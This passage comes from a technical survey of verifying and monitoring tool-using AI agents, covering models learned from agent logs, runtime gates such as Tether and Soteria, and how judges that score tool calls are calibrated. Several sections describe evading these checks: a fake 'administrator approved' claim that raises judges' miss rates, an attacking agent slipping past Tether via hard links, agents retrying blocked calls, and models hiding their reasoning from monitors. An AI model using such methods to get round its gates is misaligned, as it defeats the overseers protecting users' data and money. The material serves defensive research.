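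4. It looks for the best question to split "changes reviewed". The uncertainty of the next tool call there is 0.34 bits, and asking about the test result removes all of it.
5. In the new model, a review after failed tests leads only to editing. The highest probability of a bad commit is now 0, and the program reports the property as verified.

The agent still makes the bad commit once in 500 runs. If one of the 300 runs had happened to include it, the lookup would have succeeded and the program would have reported a real violation. The verdict on the same agent thus depends on the luck of the log. (The appendix would also accept a "plausible extension" of a recorded run as real, which might rescue the path, but it doesn't define the term.)

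Merging had added the dangerous path to the model, and refinement removed it. If the check for spuriousness is wrong, making the abstraction more precise makes it less safe. Starting from a finer tree wouldn't help, because a tree that split on the test result from the start would never have included the path.

A step that is rare in the log may also become common in use. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied planners whose simulator had passed a test by reproducing a sample of real runs. In one task, a cart moves on a track with a wall, and in the setting where contact was rarest, only 0.24% of random test runs touched the wall. A simulator that omits the wall passes the test if no sampled run touches it. The planner that used such a simulator steered toward a reward beyond the wall and ended up against the wall in every episode.

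### Three different probabilities

TriCEGAR's prototype uses Storm to compute the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that such queries range over all policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. In TriCEGAR the actions are tool calls, so the lowest probability of failure is what the most favourable tool choices would give.

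Suppose the 300 runs do contain one bad commit, so that after 20 reviews of failing code the agent edited 19 times and committed once. The probability that the next tool call is a bad commit then has three values:

| Query | Assumed tool choice after a review of failing code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | Never commit | 0% |
| Recorded frequencies | Commit 1 time in 20 | 5% |
| Highest probability | Always commit | 100% |

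Claiming that the agent is safe whatever it chooses requires the highest probability, while estimating how this particular agent behaves requires the recorded frequencies. The lowest probability can help decide whether to stop a run early, because if it is high, no choice of tools is likely to save the run. A low value shows only that a safe way forward exists, and the agent may not take it.

The same caution applies to *AgentGuard*. Koohestani proposes stopping a run when the minimum expected number of remaining steps becomes very high, since that could indicate a loop. But this minimum is calculated as if the agent leaves the loop as soon as any tool allows it, so it wouldn't rise if the agent kept choosing to search the same files. Another suggested query does cover the worst case, by computing the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix.

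### The file agent, and the missing refinement step

*TriCEGAR* demonstrates its framework on an agent that reads and writes files. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 test traces with planted anomalies, such as very long or very short runs, lopsided ratios of reads to writes, and malformed file paths. The framework detected the length and ratio anomalies but raised many false alarms on the ratios. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some abstract states merge too much, which refinement ought to correct.

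The prototype builds the first tree, the model and the trie, answers the two queries and scores runs, but it doesn't refine the abstraction. The paper leaves probabilistic refinement to future work. One obstacle is that a counterexample to a claim about probability is usually a set of paths whose combined probability is too high, so there may be no single state at which the replay can't continue. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to refine in this setting, and that a step may have to split several abstract states at once.

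The demonstration therefore tests anomaly detection, which multiplies the probabilities of a run's steps and flags runs whose product is unusually low. Longer runs have lower products, so during a run the monitor compares the agent only with earlier runs at the same checkpoint, for instance after 10 or 20 steps. Each probability is that of a tool's outcome given that the agent has chosen the tool, and the probability of the choice itself isn't included. In the merged model of the coding agent, a commit after failed tests leads to "committed" with probability 1, so it doesn't lower the run's score. After the split, the model has no such step, and the same commit would stand out immediately. Relying on the log is reasonable for an anomaly detector, which is supposed to flag whatever is new, but the same model doesn't prove that new behavior can't happen.

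No later version with a working refinement loop seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, August 2026), which covers agents that seek administrator rights, replaces hand-written states in another way. A language model proposes categories for actions and results, merges the duplicates and labels every step. A learning algorithm then merges histories based on what tends to follow them. It can therefore separate two reviews that have the same label but followed different test results, even if nobody recorded the test result as a variable. Like TriCEGAR, *ATLAS* learns only from steps in the recorded runs.

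### Checking a disputed path against the system

The replay step needs some evidence from outside the log. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, show how to get it when the code is available. They learn a finite model from traces of an ordinary program, then derive conditions that together require the model to match every step the program can take. A model checker tests these conditions on the program's code. If a condition fails, the checker returns the missing step, which they add to the traces before learning again. If the checker can't determine whether the program ever reaches the state where that step begins, they add the step anyway. This can make the model less precise, but it keeps the model sound.

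For an agent, this would mean checking the harness with any model. The coding agent's harness carries out every commit the model requests, so the loop would report the disputed path as real no matter how many clean runs the log contained.

If the harness is too complicated to analyse, the developer can try the path in a sandbox. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the steps that cause agents to fail, replays a run's recorded tool calls up to a chosen point and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. To test the disputed path, the developer would replay a run up to the review of failing code and substitute a commit for the edit. If the commit goes through, the path is real, but a single refusal would not prove that the path is impossible.

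The byte-for-byte check works because *ReplayRCA* assumes a deterministic environment whose whole state is a simple data structure. A coding agent's environment is harder to capture fully. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) preserve the files and the conversation but not running processes or open tool sessions. If the original tests failed because a background server had crashed, a restored copy may behave differently because the replay starts from a different concrete state.

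### Sampling the model where the log is thin

Neither method gives the probability that this particular language model would commit, which can only be estimated by running it again. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, used new runs in this way for physical control systems such as a water treatment plant, a decade before TriCEGAR. They too learn a Markov chain from logs and split states with predicates learned from data, but they call a counterexample spurious if the paths it represents have a total probability in the real system no higher than the requirement allows. To test this, they collect new runs until the evidence favours one side within chosen error rates. When the learned chain satisfies the property, they report that the property holds if the chain is correct.

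Studying rare events through whole runs requires many runs. Suppose the requirement allows a bad commit in 1 run out of 1,000, and the test must distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.15% with a 5% chance of error either way. By their formula, dismissing the counterexample would take 2,942 fresh runs without a bad commit.

Sampling from the disputed state takes less computation than sampling complete runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restores the exact environment at a point in a recorded run, gives the agent the same conversation and lets it continue many times with fresh randomness. The method is meant to find the point after which a run can no longer succeed, but it would also suit a disputed commit. The coding agent reviews failing code about once in 15 runs, so if 1 run in 500 has a bad commit, about 3% of those reviews end in one. Roughly 100 continuations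 from that point have a 95% chance of including a bad commit, while the same chance would take about 1,500 complete runs.

With fewer continuations, the result is easy to misread. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* uses up to 24 continuations at a point and requires an upper bound below 15%. If none of the 24 commits, the paper's formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 10%, which is consistent with the true rate of 3%. The developer should also sample from many of the 20 recorded reviews, because the code under review may affect what the agent does next.

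### Keeping unobserved steps possible

The most cautious repair is to leave the path in the learned model. If a claim about the harness is meant to hold with any language model, every tool that the harness permits stays available in every state, even if no run used it there. The highest probability of a bad commit then remains 100%, as in a check of the harness alone.

Samples may also miss some outcomes of a tool call. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) reserves some probability for missed outcomes. To compute an upper bound on an event's probability, it assumes that these outcomes always lead to the event, and to compute a lower bound, it assumes that they never do. An analyst who knows every possible outcome of an action can instead assign the reserved probability to the worst of them when computing the upper bound, which tightens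 it considerably. For an agent, a tool's documentation might list the possible outcomes.

For a claim about one language model, an interval can replace the estimate of zero. After 20 reviews of failing code with no commit, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a commit is 14%, so the step gets the interval from 0 to 14%. Storm accepts such intervals and can compute the worst case over them. The 20 reviews occurred in 300 runs, so if that rate is right, the worst case is a bad commit in about 0.9% of runs. Without any abstraction, 300 runs with no bad commit would give an upper bound of about 1%, so the interval corrects the false estimate of zero but adds little information.

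Intervals can also make the final answer very wide. Volk and colleagues show this with a children's game in which players try to collect fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins 63% of the time. When they let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the chance of winning ranged from 43% to 80%.

If the interval for a step's probability starts at zero, the step may not exist at all. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for complex requirements about the order of events over an endless run, this possibility turns the check into a game against an opponent who can remove steps, and makes some standard methods invalid. The problem doesn't arise for a safety property that the analyst has reduced to reaching a bad state.

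## Checking each tool call against a tracked abstract state

A gate between the agent and its tools can check each call when the agent requests it. The gate keeps an abstract state of the run so far, computes how the requested call would change it, and blocks the call if the new state would be bad. This lets the gate check steps that appear in no log, where a learned model fails.

The analyst doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, because only the calls that the gate allows can run. This holds even if the model is careless or an attacker controls it, and even if its harness is a single loop that offers every tool. The other two approaches require the analyst to show that the abstract model allows everything the agent does. A gate ensures this by blocking any call that the abstract model doesn't allow.

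### From single calls to whole runs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. (The last response guarantees nothing, since the model may reconsider badly.)

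In simulated household tasks, an agent constrained by hand-written rules carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

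*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rule of this kind typically inspects the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session, and that tracking more history takes custom code. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the history matters. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command treats them alike. Tether keeps a label for every file. The copy changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive", so the gate refuses the second upload. The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

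In general, a gate that tracks a state handles each call as follows:

1. The agent requests a call t while the tracked state is a.
2. The gate computes the state a′ that would follow.
3. If a′ is bad, the gate refuses the call, keeps a, and tells the agent why.
4. Otherwise the harness executes the call and the gate records a′.

If the next state depends on what the tool returns, as with a request for approval, the gate has to check every possible result before allowing the call and record the actual result afterwards.

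To prove that this works, suppose the tracked state correctly describes the real state before a call. If the gate refuses the call, nothing changes. If it allows the call and the update rule is right, the tracked state is still correct afterwards. The gate never allows a call that would make the tracked state bad, so the agent never reaches a bad real state. This resembles the earlier proof for sound abstractions, but it doesn't require listing or searching the abstract states.

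### Three conditions for the proof

The argument assumes that every relevant effect passes through the gate, that the update rules describe what the calls really do, and that the gate can refuse a call before any harm occurs. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorising agents' calls, explicitly makes similar assumptions that all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a checkpoint included in the model of the system, and that the agent can't modify the monitor. Its formal results cover only one call at a time. A gate also can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

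It is easy to check a call to a tool such as "send mail" before it runs, because the harness can hold the request during the check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) intervenes earlier, while the language model is still generating the call, so that the model produces only compliant calls.

A command line is much harder to check, because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do, and checking it after it has run would be too late. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It translates this activity into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows them, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both. The translation is conservative. If a program reads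 one file and then writes another, Tether counts this as a data flow between them, even if no data moved.

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace and model, but it also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The 344 exclude attacks that use background processes or databases, which Tether can refuse outright but can't follow in detail, and harmful edits to files the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the results don't show how well it blocks unfamiliar attacks.

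Their own attempts to break the system are more informative about the update rules. An attacking agent initially succeeded in 40% of its attempts, partly because the tracer mishandled hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of fixes, the agent never succeeded on the ten tasks they tried. A proof about abstract actions could not have revealed these errors, because they were in the translation from real actions to abstract ones.

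### Which policies a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which policies a gate can enforce when all three conditions hold. Ray requires that the gate let no violation through, whatever the sequence of requests, and that it never block or alter a call in a sequence that complies with the policy. The second requirement excludes a gate that refuses every call.

The gate in the theorem is a finite program with a fixed number of registers for storing data, and counters that it can attach to items such as recipients. It can also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about the run, which the theorem takes to be correct. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy with at least one compliant run if and only if

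- the policy is a safety property, and
- a program of the same kind can recognise the finite sequences of calls that have not yet violated it.

If both hold, the gate runs the recognising program alongside the agent and refuses any call that would take it into a violation.

For the converse, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a compliant one. Suppose an agent requests the calls of this run one by one. At each request, the calls so far could still begin a compliant run, so the gate has to let the call through. It therefore allows the whole run, which violates the policy. The gate's decisions also provide the recognising program, because the sequences it never interrupts are exactly those that have not violated the policy.

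The gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed, because it must decide on each payment before the confirmation arrives. If it allows a payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot take the money back. An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, enforces such rules by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but that works only if the payment can wait.

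A company could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property. A deadline works less well. A gate can enforce "confirmed within five calls" by refusing any fifth call that isn't a confirmation, but if the agent never confirms, the run still counts as compliant because it stops before the fifth call, leaving the payment unconfirmed.

### A spending cap for any number of recipients

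One of Ray's policies says that an assistant must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the limit is $500. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and checks each transfer against it:

| Requested transfer | Recipient's total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $300 to Alice | $300 | Allow |
| $400 to Bob | $400 | Allow |
| $250 to Alice | $550 | Refuse |
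| $200 to Alice | $500 | Allow |

The refused transfer adds nothing to Alice's total. The number of recipients need not be fixed in advance, so no finite set of abstract states covers every table the gate might hold. A checker that explores every abstract state would have trouble with this unbounded set, but the gate only has to store the current table, which is finite, and look up one entry per transfer.

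Someone may still want to examine a policy before using it, for instance to find rules that could never block anything, which are probably mistakes. Ray shows that no algorithm can find all such rules in every policy if policies can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters give a very simple machine enough memory to carry out any computation. Ray turns the machine's program into a policy in which each call advances the machine by one step, and the call that would halt it is forbidden. An algorithm that could tell whether such a policy ever blocks a call could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible.

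The gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to follow the counters one call at a time.

The question becomes decidable if the counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. For this fragment, Ray gives a PSPACE algorithm, so its memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, though it may take exponential time. It works because the infinite set of tables has an exact finite abstraction for this question, as the spending cap shows. Once a total has passed $500, its exact value no longer matters because it will never come down, so in whole dollars there are only 502 cases, from 0 to 500 and "over 500". One recipient's total never affects another's, so checking a single recipient is enough.

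The fragment also covers daily quotas, logging in before access, and sending nothing after the user withdraws permission, but not a rule that restores part of a recipient's allowance after a refund. Keeping separate totals for payments and refunds wouldn't help, because the rule would have to compare them, and such comparisons can be as expressive as counters that go down.

Outside the fragment, a person or a language model can still try to prove properties of a particular policy. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write proofs that their 24-rule policy meets seven requirements, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context. The proof language Lean checked the proofs, which cover sequences of abstract actions of any length.

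### When the facts are only probable

Ray's theorem assumes the facts are correct, but many come from classifiers or other tools that make mistakes. (The next section covers how reliably these facts can be obtained.) The simplest response is to turn each fact's probability into a yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

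The example policy comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a gate called FORGE. FORGE records which messages, calls and results may depend on each other. It holds each action while it evaluates a policy written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from given ones. The example policy blocks any call to an outside service that depends on a message mentioning a certain company's confidential information.

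A user sends some unreleased revenue figures and then asks for a press release based on them. A classifier puts the probability that the first message mentions the company at 0.45, and the second at 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both answers are "no" and the gate allows the call. But the call depends on both messages, so what matters is the probability that at least one of them mentions the company:

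| Assumption about the two messages | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| The second mentions the company only if the first does | 0.45 |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 |
| They never both mention it | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If nobody knows how the messages are related, the only safe figure for the combined probability is 0.70. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 then blocks the call, even if the true probability is 0.45.

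### The exact worst case

Longer runs need a systematic way to find the worst case. In another of their examples, an agent removes sensitive data from a file, combines the result with a second file, and sends the outcome to an outside vendor. Each command adds a Datalog rule:

| Command | Rule |
|---|---|
| Redact a.txt, save as i1.txt | i1 is sensitive if a is sensitive and the redaction fails |
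| Join b.txt and i1.txt, save as i2.txt | i2 is sensitive if b or i1 is sensitive |
| Copy i2.txt to res.txt | res is sensitive if i2 is sensitive |
| Send res.txt | Check whether res is sensitive |

The given probabilities are 0.9 that a is sensitive, 0.2 that b is sensitive, and 0.1 that the redaction fails. The method also accepts ranges of probabilities. A developer might test a redaction tool on documents with known answers and use an upper confidence limit on its failure rate.

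There are six facts, three given and three derived, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of true and false. Let μ(x) be the unknown probability of combination x. The worst case is the largest possible value of

Σ μ(x), summed over the combinations in which res is sensitive,

subject to these conditions:

- μ(x) is zero for any combination that breaks a rule.
- The combinations in which a is sensitive have a total probability of 0.9, and similarly for the other given facts.
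- No probability is negative, and all 64 add up to 1.

The quantity to maximise and the conditions are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The maximum here is 0.300. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when a is sensitive, which contributes 0.1, and b is sensitive only on other occasions, which contributes 0.2. Assuming independence gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A gate that blocks at 30% would therefore block the file under the worst-case calculation but send it under the independence assumption.

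Independence is a poor assumption for tools that repeat their mistakes. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, and the tool misses a name the first time, it will probably miss it again. If each run has a failure rate of 0.1, multiplying the two rates gives 0.01, but the probability that both runs miss the name may still be 0.1.

### A smaller problem that errs towards higher risk

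The linear program doubles in size with each extra fact, so 30 facts would need more than a billion unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite program, which keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. For 30 facts, that is 496 numbers, arranged in a symmetric table.

This is enough to express the rules, because any Datalog derivation can be broken into steps that combine at most two facts:

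P(u and w) = P(u, w)

P(u or w) = P(u) + P(w) − P(u, w)

where P(u, w) is the entry for the pair. The table also has to be positive semidefinite. This means that if we give each fact any fixed weight, add up the weights of the facts that are true, add any constant and square the result, the average computed from the table is never negative. Every real probability distribution passes this test, since squares are never negative.

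The bound may be higher than the exact worst-case risk, but never lower. Any joint distribution that the exact program allows has a table of pairwise probabilities that meets all the conditions of the smaller program and gives the same risk. The smaller program therefore covers every real possibility, plus some tables that correspond to no distribution. These extra tables can raise the maximum but not lower it, so if the bound is below the gate's threshold, the exact worst case is too. A sound abstraction involves the same trade, except that it includes impossible paths rather than impossible tables.

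The conditions as printed don't require pairwise probabilities to be at least zero. In the two-message case, this omission raises the bound from 0.70 to about 0.80. Knowledge about how facts are related can lower the bound below 0.70. For example, it falls to 0.5875 if the developer can show that the two messages are independent.

### How close the bound comes

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from a benchmark called Intercode and 377 agent runs from ATBench. They generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random, added a final step to each Intercode run that shares its output, and left out runs too large for the exact program. A call counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability reached the threshold. These are the Intercode results at a threshold of 0.5:

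| Method | Risky calls blocked | Blocked calls that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier solver that also finds safe bounds | 100% | 97.9% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| A separate threshold for each fact | 70.2% | 100% |

The semidefinite program blocked every risky call on both benchmarks at all three thresholds tested, as the proof implies it should. More interestingly, it almost never blocked other calls. It took about 0.2 seconds per Intercode run and 0.3 seconds per ATBench run, compared with 1 and 7 seconds for Praline. On problems about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.3.

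The right answers in this test come from the exact linear program, so the test measures how well each method approximates the worst case, not how many leaks a gate would stop in practice. The comparison with sampling also overstates the harm done by assuming independence. In the main test, the sampler drew each probability from anywhere within its range, whereas the worst case uses the top of the range. When the sampler also used the top, it blocked 83.0% of the risky calls at a threshold of 0.5, and the share it blocked at a threshold of 0.2 rose from 60.0% to 95.8%.

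The worst-case bound also adds up the individual risks. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, though it would be 64% if the files were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, because the bound can approach 100% over a long run even if each risk is small.

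A threshold for each call doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Ten messages that each pass with a 10% chance of a leak could together make a leak certain. To keep the total risk below a chosen level, the gate has to either apply the threshold to the probability that any message so far has leaked or divide the permitted risk among the calls. Ray divides the risk in a separate result about fallible classifiers, where each of H steps gets 1/H of it.

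### Joining the gate to a verified plan

A gate can report that a call is forbidden, but not how the agent can finish the task. *Soteria* combines a gate with the plan check described earlier, which runs before execution. Its policies are formulas about the recorded calls. One requires that before the agent cancels a reservation, it has called a tool that confirmed that none of the reservation's flights had already been flown.

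When the agent requests a call, the gate adds it provisionally to the record and evaluates the relevant formulas. If the agent tries to cancel without the check, the gate blocks the call and reports the missing step. If the agent then makes the check, gets a positive result and requests the cancellation again, the gate allows it. Throughout the run, the agent also sees a flowchart of the plan's remaining steps, which shrinks as results come in. The agent may depart from the plan as long as its calls satisfy the policies. For high-stakes work, a strict mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

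The plan also helps with requirements that a gate cannot enforce. One policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. This is a "must eventually" requirement, like confirming a payment. The verifier can reject a plan if some successful path omits this step, and the system checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task. But if the agent has departed from the plan, the final check can only report that the agent never read the file. Ray's theorem still applies to the gate.

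The evaluation covered 207 tasks from three benchmarks (airline reservations, retail orders, and long tasks with files and other tools) and four language models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.6. No run that checked tool calls against the abstract state violated a policy. The best of the other methods avoided violations on 93.0% of tasks. With Opus, the agent completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives.

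Zero violations is the expected result for a working gate, because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas the gate enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. AgentSpec, with the same policies translated into its rules, let through 7 to 21 violations on the airline tasks, depending on the model. This suggests the translation lost part of the policies, since a gate that enforced all of them would have let none through.

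To find out which parts of the system matter, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks, using the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini:

| Configuration | Completed without a violation | Tasks without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 13 |
| Add verification of the plan | 46% | 80% | 10 |
| Add reusable, verified sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 12 |
| Add the gate | 60% | 100% | 0 |

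Verifying plans alone prevented few violations, because some plans pass only part of the check and the agent doesn't have to follow them. The gate prevented the remaining violations, but its effect on task completion is less certain. In five repeated runs with the same model and fewer planning attempts, the full system completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. On the benchmark of long tasks, Opus completed 30.2% with no restrictions, counting runs that broke a policy, and 18.6% with the full system. This loss is part of the tradeoff for precision.

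The gate also relies on descriptions of what each tool does. It compares every result with the tool's description and aborts the run if they don't match, but only after the tool has acted. If a tool described as read-only also deletes a record, the gate detects the error only after the deletion, and only if the result shows it.

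## Can the abstract facts be read reliably from the real state?

The proof for a gate assumes that the tracked state correctly describes the real state before each call. Similarly, a check of the harness relies on each flag changing when the real event happens, and a learned model relies on correct labels in the recorded runs. If these facts are wrong, even a correct checker's result may not apply to the real system.

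### One missing label

The repaired office assistant blocks outside mail while a confidential reading is waiting for approval. Suppose its harness recognises confidential files by a label that employees add when saving them, and someone saves a salary list without the label.

1. The assistant reads the salary list. The harness treats it as an ordinary file, so "tainted" stays false.
2. The assistant asks to mail a summary to an outside address. The harness finds "tainted" false and sends it.

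The checker correctly proved that no mail leaves while a file labelled confidential is waiting for approval, but the company wanted this for every confidential file, labelled or not. If "uncleared" is meant to describe the real files, step 1 takes the assistant from the start state to "uncleared". The abstract model has no such step for an unlabelled file, so the soundness argument fails there.

The opposite mistake does no harm to the proof. If someone labels the lunch menu confidential, the manager gets an unnecessary request for approval. Labels can therefore be wrong as long as no confidential file lacks one. (For "approved" the dangerous direction is reversed, because the flag must never be true when nobody has approved.)

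Small error rates add up. If one confidential file in 1,000 lacks its label, an assistant that reads 500 confidential files has a 39% chance of reading at least one unlabeled file, assuming the labeling mistakes are independent.

### Where the facts come from

| Kind of fact | Example | How the system gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the harness | Tool name, amount, approval flag | From its own variables | The recorded fact is narrower than the one the policy needs |
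| Needs judgement | Does this text contain personal data? | From a person, a classifier or a language model | Misses and false alarms |
| Hidden inside a call | Which files did this script read? | By tracing the script or assuming the worst | An effect that nobody traced or listed |

One policy can need several kinds of fact. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily spending cap needs only the recipient, amount and date of each payment. A rule against emailing personal data to people outside an approved list needs an exact lookup of the recipient and a judgement about whether the text contains personal data.

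Even the exact facts have limits. The spending cap depends on a trusted clock to date each transfer correctly. An approval flag records that the manager clicked "approve", but the manager may not have read the draft.

### The trade between misses and false blocks

For facts that need judgement, many gates use a judge, a program that scores the risk of each proposed call, and block any call whose score reaches a threshold. A gate's miss rate is the share of violating calls it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless calls it blocks. Ray's theorem about enforceable policies assumes the facts are correct, so these errors need a separate analysis.

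The best possible trade follows from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any evidence x that the judge has before the call runs, compute

L(x) = P(x | violating) / P(x | harmless)

and block the calls with the highest ratios, going down the list until the miss rate is low enough. No other rule that uses the same evidence gives fewer false blocks at that miss rate. Combining several judges can't beat this limit unless the combination draws on new evidence.

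Ray tests the theory on an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless calls and on 2.5 for violating ones. The curves give these figures:

| Permitted miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

This judge is good, with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. But the two curves overlap everywhere, so any threshold short of blocking everything will miss some cases it should block.

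Longer runs worsen the trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless calls. If an agent proposes 20 violating calls and the judge independently misses each with a probability of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Reducing that chance to 5% would mean blocking 62% of harmless calls.

### What calibration certifies

Nobody knows the two curves for a real judge, so the developer has to set the threshold from examples. The method that Ray adopts, conformal calibration, works like this:

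1. Collect n calls that are known violations, and score them.
2. Choose the permitted risk δ for a run of H calls.
3. Compute k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest of the n scores as the threshold. If k is 0, block every call.

With 19 examples, a single call and a permitted risk of 10%, k = 2. If the next violation comes from the same population as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%, however bad the judge is.

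The certificate holds on average over possible calibration samples and runs, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more violations. It also requires the calibration examples to be labeled correctly and to be interchangeable with the deployed agent's violations. It does not limit false blocks. For a run of 20 calls and a total risk of 5%, the developer needs at least 399 known violations, because with fewer the method blocks everything. A version that calibrates on whole runs avoids dividing the risk by the number of calls, but it needs a collection of comparable runs.

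### Twenty-three judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The instructions were 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker tries to plant. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better. No judge was detectably better than Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weights model that scored 0.81, but with so few instructions the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

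At a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made every judge block everything, because it used only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. At a target of 10%, Gemma missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, with an upper confidence limit of 26.4%, so its true miss rate could be above the target.

These results probably understate what a judge can do in a real gate. The judges were older models and saw only the instructions, without the conversation or tool results that would show where an instruction came from. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labelled, a judge with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.98, and at a 10% target it blocked only 3% of harmless calls. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in that set but only 54% in AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both.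 A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's error rate on one set of policies will hold for another.

Rewording is a more serious problem. Ray appended a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action and left the instruction unchanged. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested, including Gemma, whose rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer violations with the claim added.

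A developer can allow for rewording during calibration by subtracting η from the permitted miss rate, where η is the most that any rewording available to the attacker could add to the actual miss rate. But testing even a hundred phrases gives only a lower bound on η, and the certificate requires an upper bound. Rewording has no effect on a spending cap or an approval flag, since neither depends on how the text is worded.

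Some monitors also check the model's written reasoning, for instance for a plan to send a file. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The absence of a written plan is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model has no plan.

### Blocking changes what the agent tries next

A judge's miss rate is an average over a set of calls. Once a gate starts blocking calls, the agent may propose different ones, and the old average no longer applies.

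Suppose a gate relies on a judge that misses 10% of violations, independently each time. One agent gives up when the gate blocks it, and another rewrites the call and tries up to ten times. The first agent gets a violation through 10% of the time, and the second does 65% of the time. Without a gate, the two agents would behave identically, because the first call would succeed. Ray proves more generally that a judge's scores, even combined with logs of ungated runs, can't determine how well a gate will work.

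To measure the effect, Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
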